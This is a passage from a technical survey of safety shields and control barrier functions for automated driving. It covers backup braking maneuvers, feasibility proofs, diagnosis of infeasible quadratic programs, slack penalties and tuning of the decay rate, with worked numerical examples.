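Formulas like these are hard to find once the car can steer, but Wiltz and colleagues show that a finite prediction can replace them. For a given state, they consider every way of driving that reaches a known safe set within a time T, find the smallest safety margin along each route, and take the largest of these minimums. The result, H, measures how much room the car can keep if it drives as well as possible.

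H is a valid barrier function because the car can follow the best route. The smallest margin on the rest of the route can't be lower than the smallest margin on the whole route. Once the car reaches the known safe set, it can keep a margin of at least some positive δ forever. When H is δ or less, the car can therefore always keep H from falling, and above δ the limit on how fast H may shrink is loose enough for the car to satisfy. The proof also assumes that T is long enough to reach the safe set from anywhere, and that H has no sudden jumps, which Wiltz and colleagues suggest checking numerically.

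One example is a vehicle that cannot stop, so it must turn to avoid danger. The known safe set contains the states in which the vehicle is at least one turning radius from a round obstacle and not moving toward it. H is calculated in advance for many positions and headings, and a small optimization program then corrects the steering and speed as the vehicle drives. In a scenario with three obstacles, the program could become infeasible when it used plain distance instead of H.

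This approach works because position and heading can be described with only three numbers. The left-turn system of Guan and colleagues uses 41, so a table with ten values for each would have 10⁴¹ entries. A shield for traffic has to calculate its barrier function during the drive, for the current state only, and there is no time to search through every way of driving.

### Braking as the backup maneuver

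Xu and colleagues solve this by fixing one maneuver in advance. In their Backup-Horizon barrier function, the backup maneuver is to brake as hard as possible until the car stops, while steering toward a point ahead on the centerline of its route. The steering keeps the car from drifting out of its lane in a bend.

The prediction has to run only until every car has stopped. Xu and colleagues show that ⌈v/(bΔt)⌉ + 2 steps are enough, where v is the car's speed, b is the maximum braking and Δt is the length of a step. The two extra steps account for the first control, which takes one step and can add as much speed as one step of full braking removes. With braking at 6 meters per second squared, a car at 10 meters per second needs 19 steps, and one at 50 kilometers per hour needs 26. The horizon therefore grows with speed, and the designer doesn't have to find a terminal safe set, because the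 final standstill serves as one.

For each constraint, the backup value B is the smallest safety margin along this prediction, starting with the next state. If the current state is safe and every B is zero or more, braking from now on will keep the car safe. To test a control u, the shield simulates one step of u followed by the backup maneuver. It requires

B(next) ≥ (1 − γ)B(now)

for every constraint.

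In the braking model, B is the current distance minus the exact stopping distance. Suppose γ is 0.2 and the car is 9.5 meters from the obstacle at 10 meters per second. It needs 5.5 meters to stop, so B is 4 and must not fall below 3.2. Holding speed would reduce B to 3. Braking at 2 meters per second squared brings the car to 8.5 meters at 9.8 meters per second, where it needs 5.3 meters to stop, so B is exactly 3.2.

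The proof of recursive feasibility has two steps. Suppose the current state is safe and every B is zero or more.

1. The first control of the backup maneuver is admissible. Applying it and then continuing the maneuver gives the prediction the shield has already made, minus its first state. Every remaining margin is at least B(now), and therefore at least (1 − γ)B(now).
2. Any admissible control leads to another state of the same kind. The condition keeps every B at zero or more. The next position is safe because B(now) already included it, and the current control can't change it.

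Repeating these steps gives an admissible control and a safe position in every later cycle. The first step covers all constraints together, so they can never conflict as they can with ordinary barrier functions, where one constraint may require braking harder and another braking less.

### One step that covers the whole future

Once every car has stopped, the predicted margins no longer change, so the smallest margin over the stopping horizon is also the smallest over an unlimited horizon. The shield checks that B is zero or more in the next state, which confirms that the car can stay safe at every later step.

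In the braking model, this check is as good as unlimited look-ahead, because no maneuver keeps more distance than full braking. For example, a 20-state check let a car starting from 22.95 meters at 20 meters per second continue into an unavoidable crash. Holding that speed would make B −0.05, so a one-step check on B, even with γ at 1, makes the car brake at 0.25 meters per second squared, which is enough to avoid the crash.

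The shield still predicts many states, but it chooses only the current control. A predictive safety filter for the 19 steps in the earlier example would have 38 unknowns, whereas this program has two.

B accounts for only one way to escape, so it can be negative even when the car can stay safe, such as when the car can no longer stop behind a parked van but could steer around it. The shield has no guarantee if it starts from such a state, and it will never let the car enter one if it starts from a safer state.

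### Solving the program and checking the answer

The predicted margins depend nonlinearly on the control, so Xu and colleagues linearize them around the proposed control and solve a quadratic program. They allow violations of the linearized constraints but penalize them very heavily, because linearization errors could otherwise make the program infeasible even when an admissible control exists.

The shield simulates the solution with the full model and accepts it only if it meets every original condition to within a rounding tolerance of 0.4 millimeters. The required clearances, 2 centimeters to the lane edge and 10 centimeters to other vehicles, absorb this tolerance. If the solution fails, the shield linearizes the violated conditions around it and solves again, up to three times. If these attempts also fail, the car applies the backup control.

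The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on the solver. A poor solution can make the car brake unnecessarily, but the shield still rejects any inadmissible control.

Model predictive shielding, an older method, uses the same test with γ set to 1. If the proposal fails, the car switches to the backup maneuver at once, whereas Xu and colleagues' method searches for the nearest control that passes. Both methods have the same safety argument.

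### Blending and replanning

Other filters change how the shield searches for a control or let it adjust the maneuver. van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, remove the quadratic-program solver by considering only mixtures of the proposed control and the backup control:

u = (1 − μ) × proposed control + μ × backup control.

Each constraint then takes the form a_i + b_iμ ≥ 0. The filter uses the smallest μ that satisfies them all. This is the largest value of −a_i/b_i among the constraints with positive b_i, or 0 if none of these values is positive. A solution always exists because μ = 1 gives the backup control.

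This filter also solves fewer differential equations. For a state with n numbers, a standard backup filter solves n + n² equations to calculate how the whole predicted path responds to a change in each part of the current state. Blending needs the response in only two directions, which takes 3n equations. This reduces 72 equations to 24 for the eight-number aircraft model that van Wijk and colleagues simulated, and would reduce 30 to 15 for the five-number car model of Xu and colleagues.

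But a mixture can miss a much better control. In the parked-van example, the constraint was −acceleration + 2·steering ≥ 1 and the policy proposed (1, 0). Projection gave (0.6, 0.8), which steers around the van. If the backup control is (−4, 0), the smallest sufficient μ is 0.4 and the result is (−1, 0). The car brakes without steering, and the proposed control changes by more than twice as much as under projection. The proof also assumes that the controller acts continuously, so a version that updates every tenth of a second would need its own check, as the formula v²/20 did.

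Safari and Hoagg (2026), in *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, address the limits of a fixed backup maneuver. Their controller keeps a plan, such as a list of control values joined by straight lines, and can reshape it while driving. The plan must stay safe throughout and end in a known safe set. In each cycle, one quadratic program chooses the current control, the changes to the plan and how fast to shorten its horizon.

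This program always has a solution while some of the plan remains, because the controller can follow the plan unchanged and shorten the horizon by the time elapsed. The path then loses only the part already driven, so its smallest margin can't fall and its endpoint stays the same. When the plan runs out, the vehicle is in the known safe set and a backup controller takes over. This is a continuous-time version of Wabersich and Zeilinger's stored-plan argument.

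The approach lets a vehicle steer around an obstacle when a fixed braking maneuver would make it stop. Its program minimizes both a cost over the predicted path and the distance from its own plan. To use it as a shield, an engineer would have to change the objective to minimize the distance from a learned policy's proposal. The feasibility proof would still apply because it depends only on the constraints.

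### What the guarantee assumes about other drivers

A stopped car is safe only if nobody drives into it. Xu and colleagues handle this by assuming that all vehicles are automated and cooperative. In every cycle, the vehicles exchange their positions, speeds, routes and dimensions over a link with no failures or delay. Each vehicle then predicts what would happen if it and its neighbors all performed the backup maneuver. It can ignore any vehicle that is too far away to collide with before both have stopped. For two cars traveling at 10 meters per second, that distance is about 29 meters.

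Two cars that choose their controls at the same time could each use up the same spare distance, so the method limits each car to a share of it. For each predicted moment, both cars calculate how much closer they may come than in the backup prediction, measured along a fixed line between their predicted positions. The car approaching from behind gets the larger share because it has more use for the distance. If it is 10 meters behind the other, its share under the published formula is 76%. The guarantee holds for any division that adds up to 100%, but the method rejects some safe combinations in which one car uses more than its share and the other uses less.

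The proof also assumes that the vehicle model is exact, and it covers only the moments at which the computer acts. The cars must start in a state from which braking keeps them all safe, and this must still be true when another vehicle joins. The guarantee does not cover pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers.

Whether the left turn is safe depends on these assumptions. In the earlier example, a car entered the oncoming lane at 3 meters per second while another approached at 10, with 15 meters between their nearest circle centers. If both brake at 6 meters per second squared, the oncoming car stops within about 9 meters and the turning car within about 1, so they don't touch. The shield of Xu and colleagues could therefore allow the turn. If the oncoming driver is a human who doesn't brake, allowing the turn can lead to a collision. A shield for mixed traffic would have to rule out stopping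 in the oncoming lane. Before entering that lane, the car could stop short of it as its backup maneuver, but once in the lane, it would have to drive on and clear it.

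## When no admissible control exists

A shield with a verified backup maneuver always has an admissible control while its assumptions hold. Those assumptions sometimes fail on the road, and many shields have no such maneuver. When the quadratic program is infeasible, the solver returns no usable control, but the car still needs a command before the control cycle ends.

### Why the program has no solution

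The car may already be in a state from which no control can prevent a violation. A short look-ahead horizon lets this happen, and so does a delay between a command and its effect. At 20 meters per second, a car travels 4 meters during a 0.2-second delay. Kiss, Daş and colleagues (2026) explain in *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* that a controller that does not account for the delay tests its constraint at the current state, although the command will act on a later one, so it reacts too late and too strongly. They instead predict the state in which the command will take effect and apply the constraint there.

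Sometimes the car is still safe, but its brakes or steering are too weak to meet the condition the shield imposes. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) points out that, with control limits, an arbitrary safety margin may not be a valid barrier function. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with an object at position 2, moving at −2.8, whose acceleration must stay between −2 and 2. One of its margins is position + velocity + 1, which equals 0.2. The barrier condition requires an acceleration of at least 2.6, so the quadratic program is infeasible. But if the object accelerates at 2, this margin falls to 0.04 and then rises again, so it never becomes negative.

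Two constraints can also conflict. If the car ahead makes it necessary to brake at 3 meters per second squared or more, and a car close behind makes it unsafe to brake at more than 2, the shield can satisfy either constraint but not both.

Linearization can remove every safe control, for example by committing the car to the blocked side of an obstacle. The shield can also be left with no admissible control when another road user does something the prediction excluded. *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions* (Wang, 2022) describes a driver who cuts in illegally as the typical case for its highway shield.

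Finally, the program may have a solution that the solver did not find. *Risk-Budgeted Control Framework for Improved Performance and Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Chang, Renganathan and Ahmed, 2025) reports that at 20 to 50 cycles per second, solvers often return the same "infeasible" status whether the problem is truly infeasible or the calculation stopped early.

### Finding the cause in a log

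The proposed control appears only in the program's objective, so, as Mousavi and colleagues note, it has no effect on whether a solution exists. (It can have one if the shield linearizes around the proposal.) An engineer should therefore look at the constraints and at the preceding cycles, not at what the policy proposed when the program failed. The log needs the measured state, every a and b, the control limits, the solver's status and the earlier forecasts for other vehicles. These tests then separate the causes:

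| Offline test | Result | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Solve the logged program again without a time limit | A solution exists | Solver failure |
| Compare the other vehicles' positions with the earlier forecasts | A vehicle is outside its forecast | Unpredicted behavior |
| Try a fine grid of controls in the full nonlinear model | A control passes | Linearization |
| Compare each constraint alone with the control limits | One constraint fails by itself | Weak controls, or a violation that is already unavoidable |
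| Compare all constraints together | Each passes alone, but no control passes all | Conflict |

The fourth test leaves two possibilities. To tell them apart, the engineer can simulate full braking and several swerves from the logged state and check whether the car avoids contact, which is the real requirement, instead of whether it meets the shield's condition. If any maneuver avoids contact, the condition was stricter than necessary. If none does, contact was probably already unavoidable, though this is certain only when the best maneuver is known, such as full braking on a straight road. Repeating the simulation from earlier cycles finds the last moment when the car could still avoid contact, which is usually where the error lies.

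More than one test can succeed, so it is worth running all five. For example, an illegal cut-in may also leave the brakes too weak to satisfy the condition.

### Comparing a constraint with the limits

For one constraint aᵀu ≥ b, the test that Autenrieb and colleagues run before their search is enough. If each control has its own range, the largest possible value of aᵀu is

M = Σ max(a_j u_j,min, a_j u_j,max).

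The constraint has a solution exactly when M ≥ b. In the parked-van example, the constraint is −acceleration + 2·steering ≥ 1. If the acceleration can range from −4 to 2 and the steering from −0.5 to 0.5, M is 4 + 1 = 5, which exceeds b = 1 by 4.

Separate ranges for braking and cornering can make M too large, because the two share the tires' grip. If the tires can supply 6 meters per second squared in total, a square that allows 6 in each direction includes combinations of up to 8.5. Wang replaces the true limit, a circle, with 16 straight lines inside it, which keeps the constraints linear. If the lines form a regular polygon, this gives up at most 2% of the grip.

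When several constraints act on the same combination of controls, Mousavi and colleagues compare the largest lower bound with the smallest upper bound to check whether any control satisfies them all. In the conflict between the cars ahead and behind, the constraint for the car behind requires an acceleration of at least −2 and the constraint for the car ahead requires at most −3, so no acceleration satisfies both.

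A general proof of infeasibility assigns a weight of zero or more to each constraint a·u ≥ b, including the control limits. If the weighted a's sum to zero and the weighted b's sum to more than zero, no control u can satisfy every constraint. The constraints with nonzero weights are the ones in conflict. Here, the car ahead gives −acceleration ≥ 3 and the car behind gives acceleration ≥ −2, so adding them with weights of 1 gives 0 ≥ 1, which is false. For a car's two controls, such a proof never needs more than three constraints.

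### Barrier authority

The test for a single constraint covers one state. Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti (2026), in *Constricting Tubes for Prescribed-Time Safe Control*, extend the idea to a region. They define barrier authority as the fastest rate at which a margin h can grow under the control limits:

σ(x) = largest possible rate of change of h in state x.

A continuous-time barrier condition requires the rate of change of the margin h to be at least −κh, where the constant κ sets how fast the margin may shrink. The condition has a solution when the authority σ(x) is at least −κh(x), which restates the comparison of M with b. At the edge of the safe set, where h is zero, the authority must be zero or more. Inside the set it may be negative, down to −κh(x), because the condition allows the margin to shrink there.

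For example, suppose a car must keep a following distance in meters of at least 1.8 times its speed v in meters per second, so h is the gap minus 1.8v. If the car can brake at up to 5 meters per second squared and the leader holds its speed, the authority σ is 9 minus the closing speed, in meters per second. It is 5 when the car is closing at 4, and negative when the car is closing at more than 9.

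The smallest authority over a region, σ_min, indicates how quickly the car can recover from a violation. Gadginmath and colleagues relax the margin by the initial violation r₀, then reduce this allowance steadily to zero over a time T. Their program stays feasible throughout the region if

T ≥ r₀/σ_min.

If another driver cuts in and leaves the gap 10 meters too short, the car is guaranteed to restore the gap within 2 seconds as long as the closing speed never exceeds 4 meters per second. Full braking would restore it in only 1.2 seconds, because control authority grows as the closing speed falls. But if the car ahead also brakes, control authority drops and the guarantee may fail, so σ_min has to account for the worst behavior the designer wants to cover.

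### Slack with a penalty

The most common way to keep the program solvable is to let it violate a safety constraint at a price:

minimize (u − u0)ᵀ(u − u0) + ρs²

subject to aᵀu ≥ b − s and s ≥ 0.

The slack s is the size of the violation and ρ is the penalty. Slack should apply only to safety constraints, as in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026), and not to the control limits, because the vehicle cannot brake harder than its physical limit, whatever the penalty.

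This program always has a solution, but *Universal Barrier Functions for Safety and Stability of Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that the resulting control need not be safe. It can violate the constraint even when a safe control exists. Ignoring control limits, if the proposal misses the constraint by D, the solution leaves a violation of

s = D/(1 + ρaᵀa).

In the van example, D is 2 and aᵀa is 5:

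| Penalty ρ | Acceleration | Steering | Remaining violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.04 |
| No slack allowed | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0 |

With the weakest penalty, the car barely steers and two-thirds of the shortfall remains. The ride is smoother only because the car passes closer to the van than the constraint permits.

A penalty proportional to s instead of s² avoids this if its weight is large enough. In the van example, any weight above 0.8 gives zero violation. But the necessary weight varies with the state, so it is simpler to solve the hard program first and add slack only if that fails. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), which concerns unmanned boats, adds slack only to the constraints that make the program infeasible and penalizes that slack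 heavily.

Chang and colleagues tested filters with slack in 300 simulated encounters between a car and three pedestrians, whose measured positions could be off by 5 meters in each direction. A filter with slack that treated these measurements as exact kept the required distance in 67% of runs, while four filters that allowed for the uncertainty did so in 94–98%. The gap is therefore weak evidence against slack. Two filters that both modeled the uncertainty offer a fairer comparison, and they succeeded in 97% of runs with slack and 98% without.

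They also limit how much violation can accumulate. In any five consecutive steps, at least four must exceed the barrier condition by a chosen surplus of 1, and the remaining step may fall short of the condition by at most 3.8. The surplus from the four steps offsets that shortfall, so a car that is safe at the start of the five steps is also safe at the end. This guarantee holds only if a control within the cap exists at every step. If the car is already in a state where no control can restore safety, limiting the slack does not help.

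### Deciding which constraint gives way

Slack variables give all constraints the same priority unless the designer ranks them. In the conflict between the cars ahead and behind, equal and very large penalties on s² make the shield brake at about 2.5 meters per second squared, which misses both requirements by 0.5. With a strict ranking, the shield finds the smallest possible violation of the most important constraint, holds that violation constant, and then does the same for the next constraint. If the car ahead ranks first, the shield brakes at 3 and violates only the constraint for the car behind.

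When the quadratic program is infeasible on the highway, Wang's shield first replaces the safe-distance constraint for the vehicle behind with a weaker one meant only to prevent contact. It relaxes this constraint first because the traffic rules in the model require a safe distance to the vehicle ahead but not to the one behind.

The shield also allows more time to restore violated margins. By default, it requires a negative margin to return to zero within one cycle of 0.04 seconds, so a shortfall of 2 meters would have to close at 50 meters per second. The relaxed program can lower this required rate, but doing so incurs a penalty. The required rate cannot go below zero, so a violated margin is never allowed to get worse. If the barrier authority is negative, even the relaxed program has no solution, and the shield needs a separate fallback.

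In tests on recorded German highway traffic, Wang's shielded agent had no collisions, while an agent trained and tested without the shield collided in 3.07% of scenarios. This compares the whole shield with no shield, so it does not isolate the effect of the relaxation.

### The last valid plan and the emergency stop

A shield that stores plans ending in a terminal safe set can carry out the rest of its most recent plan, while one that checks only the next state has no stored plan to use. Continuing the stored plan is a good response to a solver failure or a poor linearization, since neither makes the plan unsafe. It is a much weaker response to an illegal cut-in, because the plan relied on a forecast that has proved wrong. The shield should therefore simulate the rest of the plan against the latest measurements before using it.

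An emergency stop needs no stored plan, but it is guaranteed to be safe only if the shield has verified it. In Krasowski and colleagues' lane-changing system, a verified fail-safe controller takes over when the system finds no safe action. Unverified full braking usually lowers the impact speed if a frontal collision is unavoidable, but it can leave the car in a crossing lane or cause a rear-end collision.

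Suppose a car travels at 20 meters per second with an obstacle 42 meters ahead and a follower 15 meters behind at the same speed. The follower's driver reacts after 1 second and then brakes at 8 meters per second squared. If the car also brakes at 8, the follower hits it after about 2.4 seconds, at a relative speed of 8 meters per second. If the car brakes at 5, it avoids both collisions, because it stops after 40 meters and the follower never comes closer than about 8 meters.

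Wang's shield assumes, for simplicity, that followers react instantly and brake as hard as the shielded car. At equal speeds, the safe distance to a follower is then zero, but a follower that takes 1 second to react at 20 meters per second needs 20 meters.

### A softened problem that leads back to safety

Slack makes the current program solvable, but it doesn't ensure that the hard program will become solvable again. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, add this property to their predictive safety filter. In each cycle, the new filter solves two problems. The first finds the least violation any plan can achieve. For a single safety margin g, it is:

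minimize ws_N + s_0 + … + s_{N−1}

subject to, for i = 0, …, N − 1:

- x_{i+1} = f(x_i, u_i)
- u_i is within the physical limits
- g(x_i) ≥ Δ_i − s_i

and h_f(x_N) ≥ −s_N, with every slack zero or more.

Here f is the prediction model, w is a large weight, and h_f is a barrier function for the terminal safe set. The buffers Δ_i start at zero and grow with i. This problem has a solution from any state, because the slacks can be as large as necessary. The problem doesn't depend on the proposed control, so the computer can solve it while the policy is still running.

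The second problem fixes the slacks at these values and finds the plan whose first control is closest to the proposal. If all the slacks are zero, this is an ordinary predictive safety filter with slightly stricter constraints. Otherwise, the policy's proposal only affects which of the plans with the least possible violation is chosen.

Because the buffers grow with each predicted step, the violation shrinks from one cycle to the next. Suppose the best plan has a slack of 0.3 three steps ahead. One cycle later, the same predicted state is two steps ahead. Without growing buffers, the total slack would still be 0.3, and a new plan could postpone the violation again. If each buffer is 0.004 larger than the one before, the requirement on that state is now 0.004 looser, so its slack falls to 0.296.

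The buffers don't help if the plan ends outside the terminal safe set. In that case, the proof requires that some control increases h_f, so extending the old plan by one step reduces the last slack. The weight w must be large enough for this reduction to outweigh any new violation near the end of the plan.

Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that the minimum total constraint violation is itself a barrier function (with the sign reversed). From every state in a known recovery region, the total violation falls and the car converges to the safe set, where the violation is zero. The program with hard constraints has a solution everywhere in that set. They simulated a car that had to stay within 2 meters of a centerline, with a target speed of 5 meters per second, planning 2.5 seconds ahead. All the runs they show started at the edge of the recovery region and returned to the safe set.

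The proof assumes an exact model, fixed constraints and no further disturbances, and it doesn't limit how long the return can take. Its guarantee suits constraints that a car can break and later satisfy again, such as a lane boundary or a following distance. Eventual recovery is not enough if the car hits another car, and the simulation included no other vehicles.

### Checking before the car drives

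Engineers can look for infeasible states before deployment. A shield's rules are realizable if at least one control satisfies them in every situation that can arise. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Corsi and colleagues, 2024) uses automated logic tools to prove realizability for a small robot that steers around obstacles.

Their shield has rules against collisions and a rule against repeating an action in the same place, which stops the robot from going in circles. Together, these rules can forbid every action. In one version, the shield found an allowed action at every step of 500 test episodes, but the logical check proved that some situations had none. The tests were too few to rule out such situations, since a failure rate of up to about 0.6% per episode remains plausible after 500 independent episodes with no failures.

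Realizability guarantees that some control satisfies the written rules, but those rules may not cover every danger. Even with a realizable shield, the robot collided in about 1% of runs when its policy could not detect obstacles, because obstacles could lie between its distance sensor's 23 beams. Rules about the next step are enough for this robot because its model has no momentum, but a car's rules would have to include speed and stopping distance.

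The method requires known, deterministic dynamics, and its difficulty grows exponentially with the number and complexity of the rules. It also covers states the shielded robot could never reach, so it may reject a shield that would always work in practice.

For linear systems, Mousavi and colleagues use a single linear program to determine whether the shield has a solution everywhere in a region described by linear inequalities, without searching through individual states. The linear program can also select the barrier settings, and a related test identifies conflicts that no choice of the final settings can remove. In their example with the infeasible state, they first tightened two settings, which excluded that state from the guaranteed region. The shield then had a solution throughout the smaller region whenever the remaining setting, shared by all five constraints, was at least 7/19.

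No comparable test covers a busy junction, where the left-turn system's state has 41 numbers and the constraints are nonlinear. An engineer could check the car with one neighbor at a time, using only the gap and the two speeds. A grid with 100 values for each of these three quantities has a million states, which a computer can test quickly, although the states between grid points need a separate error bound. Even if every check passed, the constraints for two neighbors, such as the car ahead and the car behind, could still conflict.

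## Setting how cautious the shield is

A shield can be too cautious to be useful even if it always has an admissible control. Several settings affect how cautious it is, in different ways.

### Two meanings of "conservative"

Engineers call a shield conservative for two different faults. Its safe region may be smaller than it could be, so the shield keeps the car out of states from which it could have stayed safe. The shield may also intervene early, braking or steering while the car is still well inside that region.

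A single parameter can cause both, as Yang and colleagues found in their braking task. They used the barrier function h = d − kv², where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed, and let it shrink by at most a tenth per step. The term kv² is the stopping distance of a car that brakes at 1/(2k) m/s². With k = 0.05, the assumed braking is 10 m/s², the car's real limit, and the minimum allowed distance at 10 m/s is 5 meters. With k = 0.5, the assumed braking is only 1 m/s², and the minimum distance rises to 50 meters. From the same starting state, the controller braked at once with the larger k but held its speed for a while first with the smaller k.

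They then kept k at 0.05 but removed the limit on how much h could shrink per step, so h only had to be zero or more now and at the next step. The car braked later but the accepted region stayed the same, which shows that the shield can intervene earlier or later without any change in that region.

The two faults need different fixes. With k at 0.5, a car 40 meters from the obstacle and moving at 10 meters per second is outside the accepted region no matter how fast h is allowed to shrink, so only a better estimate of the car's braking ability will help. If the region is right but the corrections come too early, the decay rate γ needs to change.

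### The decay rate as a time gap

In the barrier condition h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)h(now), γ is the largest share of the margin that the car may use up in one step. With the stopping-distance barrier h = d − v²/20, a car 10 meters from an obstacle and moving at 10 meters per second has an h of 5. If γ is 0.1, the next h must be at least 4.5. The next distance is 9 meters whatever the car does, so v²/20 may be at most 4.5, which limits the next speed to 9.49 meters per second. The car therefore has to brake at about 5.1 meters per second squared. If γ is 0.2, the next h must be at least 4, and the car can meet that limit by holding its speed.

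Holding speed v uses up 0.1v meters of margin per step, so the shield starts to brake once h falls below 0.1v/γ. That is the distance the car covers in 0.1/γ seconds. In effect, γ adds a time gap to the stopping distance:

| γ | Added time gap | Distance at which braking starts, at 10 m/s | Braking required at 10 m and 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 s | 25 m | 7.8 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 1 s | 15 m | 5.1 m/s² |
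| 0.2 | 0.5 s | 10 m | none |
| 1 | 0.1 s | 6 m | none |

The gap is the control cycle length divided by γ, so an engineer who halves the cycle to 0.05 seconds and leaves γ at 0.1 also halves the gap, probably without meaning to.

The last column applies when an obstacle appears suddenly at 10 meters. If the car can see the obstacle from far away, a small γ makes for gentler braking. Suppose the policy keeps proposing to hold whatever speed the car has. With γ at 0.1, braking builds up slowly from about 15 meters out and peaks at 5.6 meters per second squared. With γ at 0.2, it starts at 10 meters and climbs past 9. (In that run the small error in v²/20 also makes the program infeasible in the last 30 centimeters.)

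There is also a lower limit on γ. From 10 meters and 10 meters per second, full braking brings h to 4.95, so the program is infeasible for any γ below 0.01, although the car has nearly twice the distance it needs. One remedy is to make the decay rate a variable in the program. *Optimal Decay Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026) describes this method, which multiplies the permitted decay by a variable ω and penalizes the squared distance between ω and a preferred value. Inside the safe set, a large enough ω always satisfies the condition. At the boundary h is zero, so ω has no effect, and the car still needs a control that keeps it from leaving the set. A shield that acts in discrete steps would also have to cap the resulting γ at 1, since a higher value would let h become negative.

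### Trading the decay rate against the horizon

A small γ can partly replace a long look-ahead horizon. In *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function* (2020), Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath tested this on a simulated point that had to travel from (−5, −5) to (0, 0) past a round obstacle with a radius of 1.5 meters. The point could accelerate at up to 1 meter per second squared along each axis, and each step lasted 0.2 seconds. They compared a controller that imposed a barrier condition on every predicted step with one that only required each predicted position to lie outside the obstacle.

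| Constraint | Steps predicted | Closest approach | Mean computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, γ = 0.1 | 5 | 1.48 m | 28 ms |
| Barrier, γ = 0.2 | 5 | 0.79 m | 28 ms |
| Barrier, γ = 0.3 | 5 | 0.44 m | 28 ms |
| Barrier, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0.11 m | 28 ms |
| Distance only | 5 | infeasible | – |
| Distance only | 7 | 0.00 m | 33 ms |
| Distance only | 15 | 0.00 m | 48 ms |
| Distance only | 30 | 0.00 m | 62 ms |

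With γ at about 0.25, the five-step barrier controller began to turn at about the same place as the seven-step distance controller. A barrier condition can take effect much earlier than a distance constraint because it limits how fast the vehicle approaches the obstacle, whereas a distance constraint has no effect until some position the vehicle could reach within the horizon lies inside the obstacle.

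The braking car example shows roughly how γ corresponds to the length of a forecast. If the margin is just the distance d to the obstacle, the car may hold its speed as long as 0.1v ≤ γd, which means until the obstacle is 1/γ steps away at that speed. A one-step condition with γ = 0.1 therefore starts to slow the car at about the point where a ten-step forecast at constant speed would first reach the obstacle.

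When the safety margin is plain distance, a γ low enough to make the short check safe also makes the shield too cautious, because plain distance ignores braking ability. A car at the limit of this condition has to lose a fraction γ of its speed in every step, which takes braking of 10γv. If the brakes can deliver at most 10 meters per second squared, γ can be no more than 1/v. At 20 meters per second, that limits γ to 0.05, and the car has to stay 40 meters from the obstacle even though it needs only 21 to stop. A margin based on stopping distance avoids this loss, and γ then controls only the timing.

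A longer horizon and a small γ are not fully interchangeable. Even with a horizon of 30 steps, or 6 seconds, the distance controller did not noticeably act to avoid the obstacle until it was close. A barrier controller that predicted a single step, with γ at 0.4, did not reach its goal in the time allowed, while one that predicted eight steps did.

Greater caution did not require more effort here. The sum of squared accelerations was lowest at γ = 0.2 (7.5, compared with 8.5 to 9.1 for the distance controllers), presumably because an early turn can be gentle. But these controllers planned the whole route themselves, and a shield that corrects another policy's proposals might not have the same advantage. Zeng and colleagues also stress that a γ that works in one state may be infeasible in a later one, and they do not prove recursive feasibility.

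### Shapes and forecasts

Some of a shield's caution comes from approximations that changing γ can't correct. Xue and Figueroa (2026), in *No Undesirable Equilibria, No Collisions*, note that approximating obstacles with round shapes speeds up computation but can eliminate workable solutions. For example, the circles in Guan and colleagues' left-turn shield could shrink from a radius of 2.5 meters to 1.77 meters and still cover each car. The required distance between centers would then fall from 5 meters to 3.54 meters, so two cars could drive side by side in adjacent lanes, which are spaced 3.75 meters apart.

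Forecasts of other drivers usually matter more. If a neighboring vehicle's acceleration is bounded by 3 meters per second squared, its position after 4 seconds is uncertain by 24 meters either way. A bound of 0.2 meters per second squared reduces that to 1.6 meters.

Rui Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, built a planner that learns this bound for each neighbor while driving. It starts with a deliberately narrow range of accelerations, 0.2 meters per second squared lengthwise and 0.1 sideways. Whenever the neighbor accelerates outside that range, the planner enlarges the range just enough to include the new observation. It then uses the range to compute all the positions the neighbor could reach over the next 4 seconds, in 50 steps of 0.08 seconds.

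The planner then optimizes two trajectories together. The nominal trajectory assumes that neighbors keep their speed, and the contingency trajectory avoids every position they could reach. The two must be identical for the first five steps, so the car can follow the efficient nominal trajectory for now and still be able to switch to the safe one.

They tested it on a cut-in from recorded highway traffic, with 11 starting gaps and three runs for each:

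| Planner | Collisions | Mean speed | Closest approach | Peak sideways jerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant-speed forecast | 27% | 19.9 m/s | 0.31 m | 3.2 m/s³ |
| Worst case, ±3 m/s² | 0% | 15.8 m/s | 6.53 m | 7.1 m/s³ |
| Learned range, two trajectories | 0% | 19.3 m/s | 1.48 m | 3.1 m/s³ |
| Learned range, one trajectory | 0% | 14.3 m/s | 5.61 m | 10.2 m/s³ |

Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, and passengers feel it as a jolt. The learned range kept almost all the speed of the constant-speed forecast without its collisions. But learning was not enough by itself, since the planner that made a single trajectory avoid the whole learned range was the slowest of the four. That planner was an earlier design with a different solver, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the second trajectory. The result is still plausible, because a single plan has to suit every possible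 behavior. A shield with a backup maneuver already works in a similar way, as only the backup has to stay clear of everything the neighbor might do.

The decay rate γ hardly mattered in this planner. Raising it from 0.2 to 1 changed the closest approach from 1.51 to 1.47 meters and the mean speed by 0.1 meters per second. The planner looks 4 seconds ahead and already avoids a widened set of positions, so γ adds little. Sensor noise had a much larger effect. When the noise covariance was five times the normal value, the planner slowed to 16.4 meters per second with no change in its settings.

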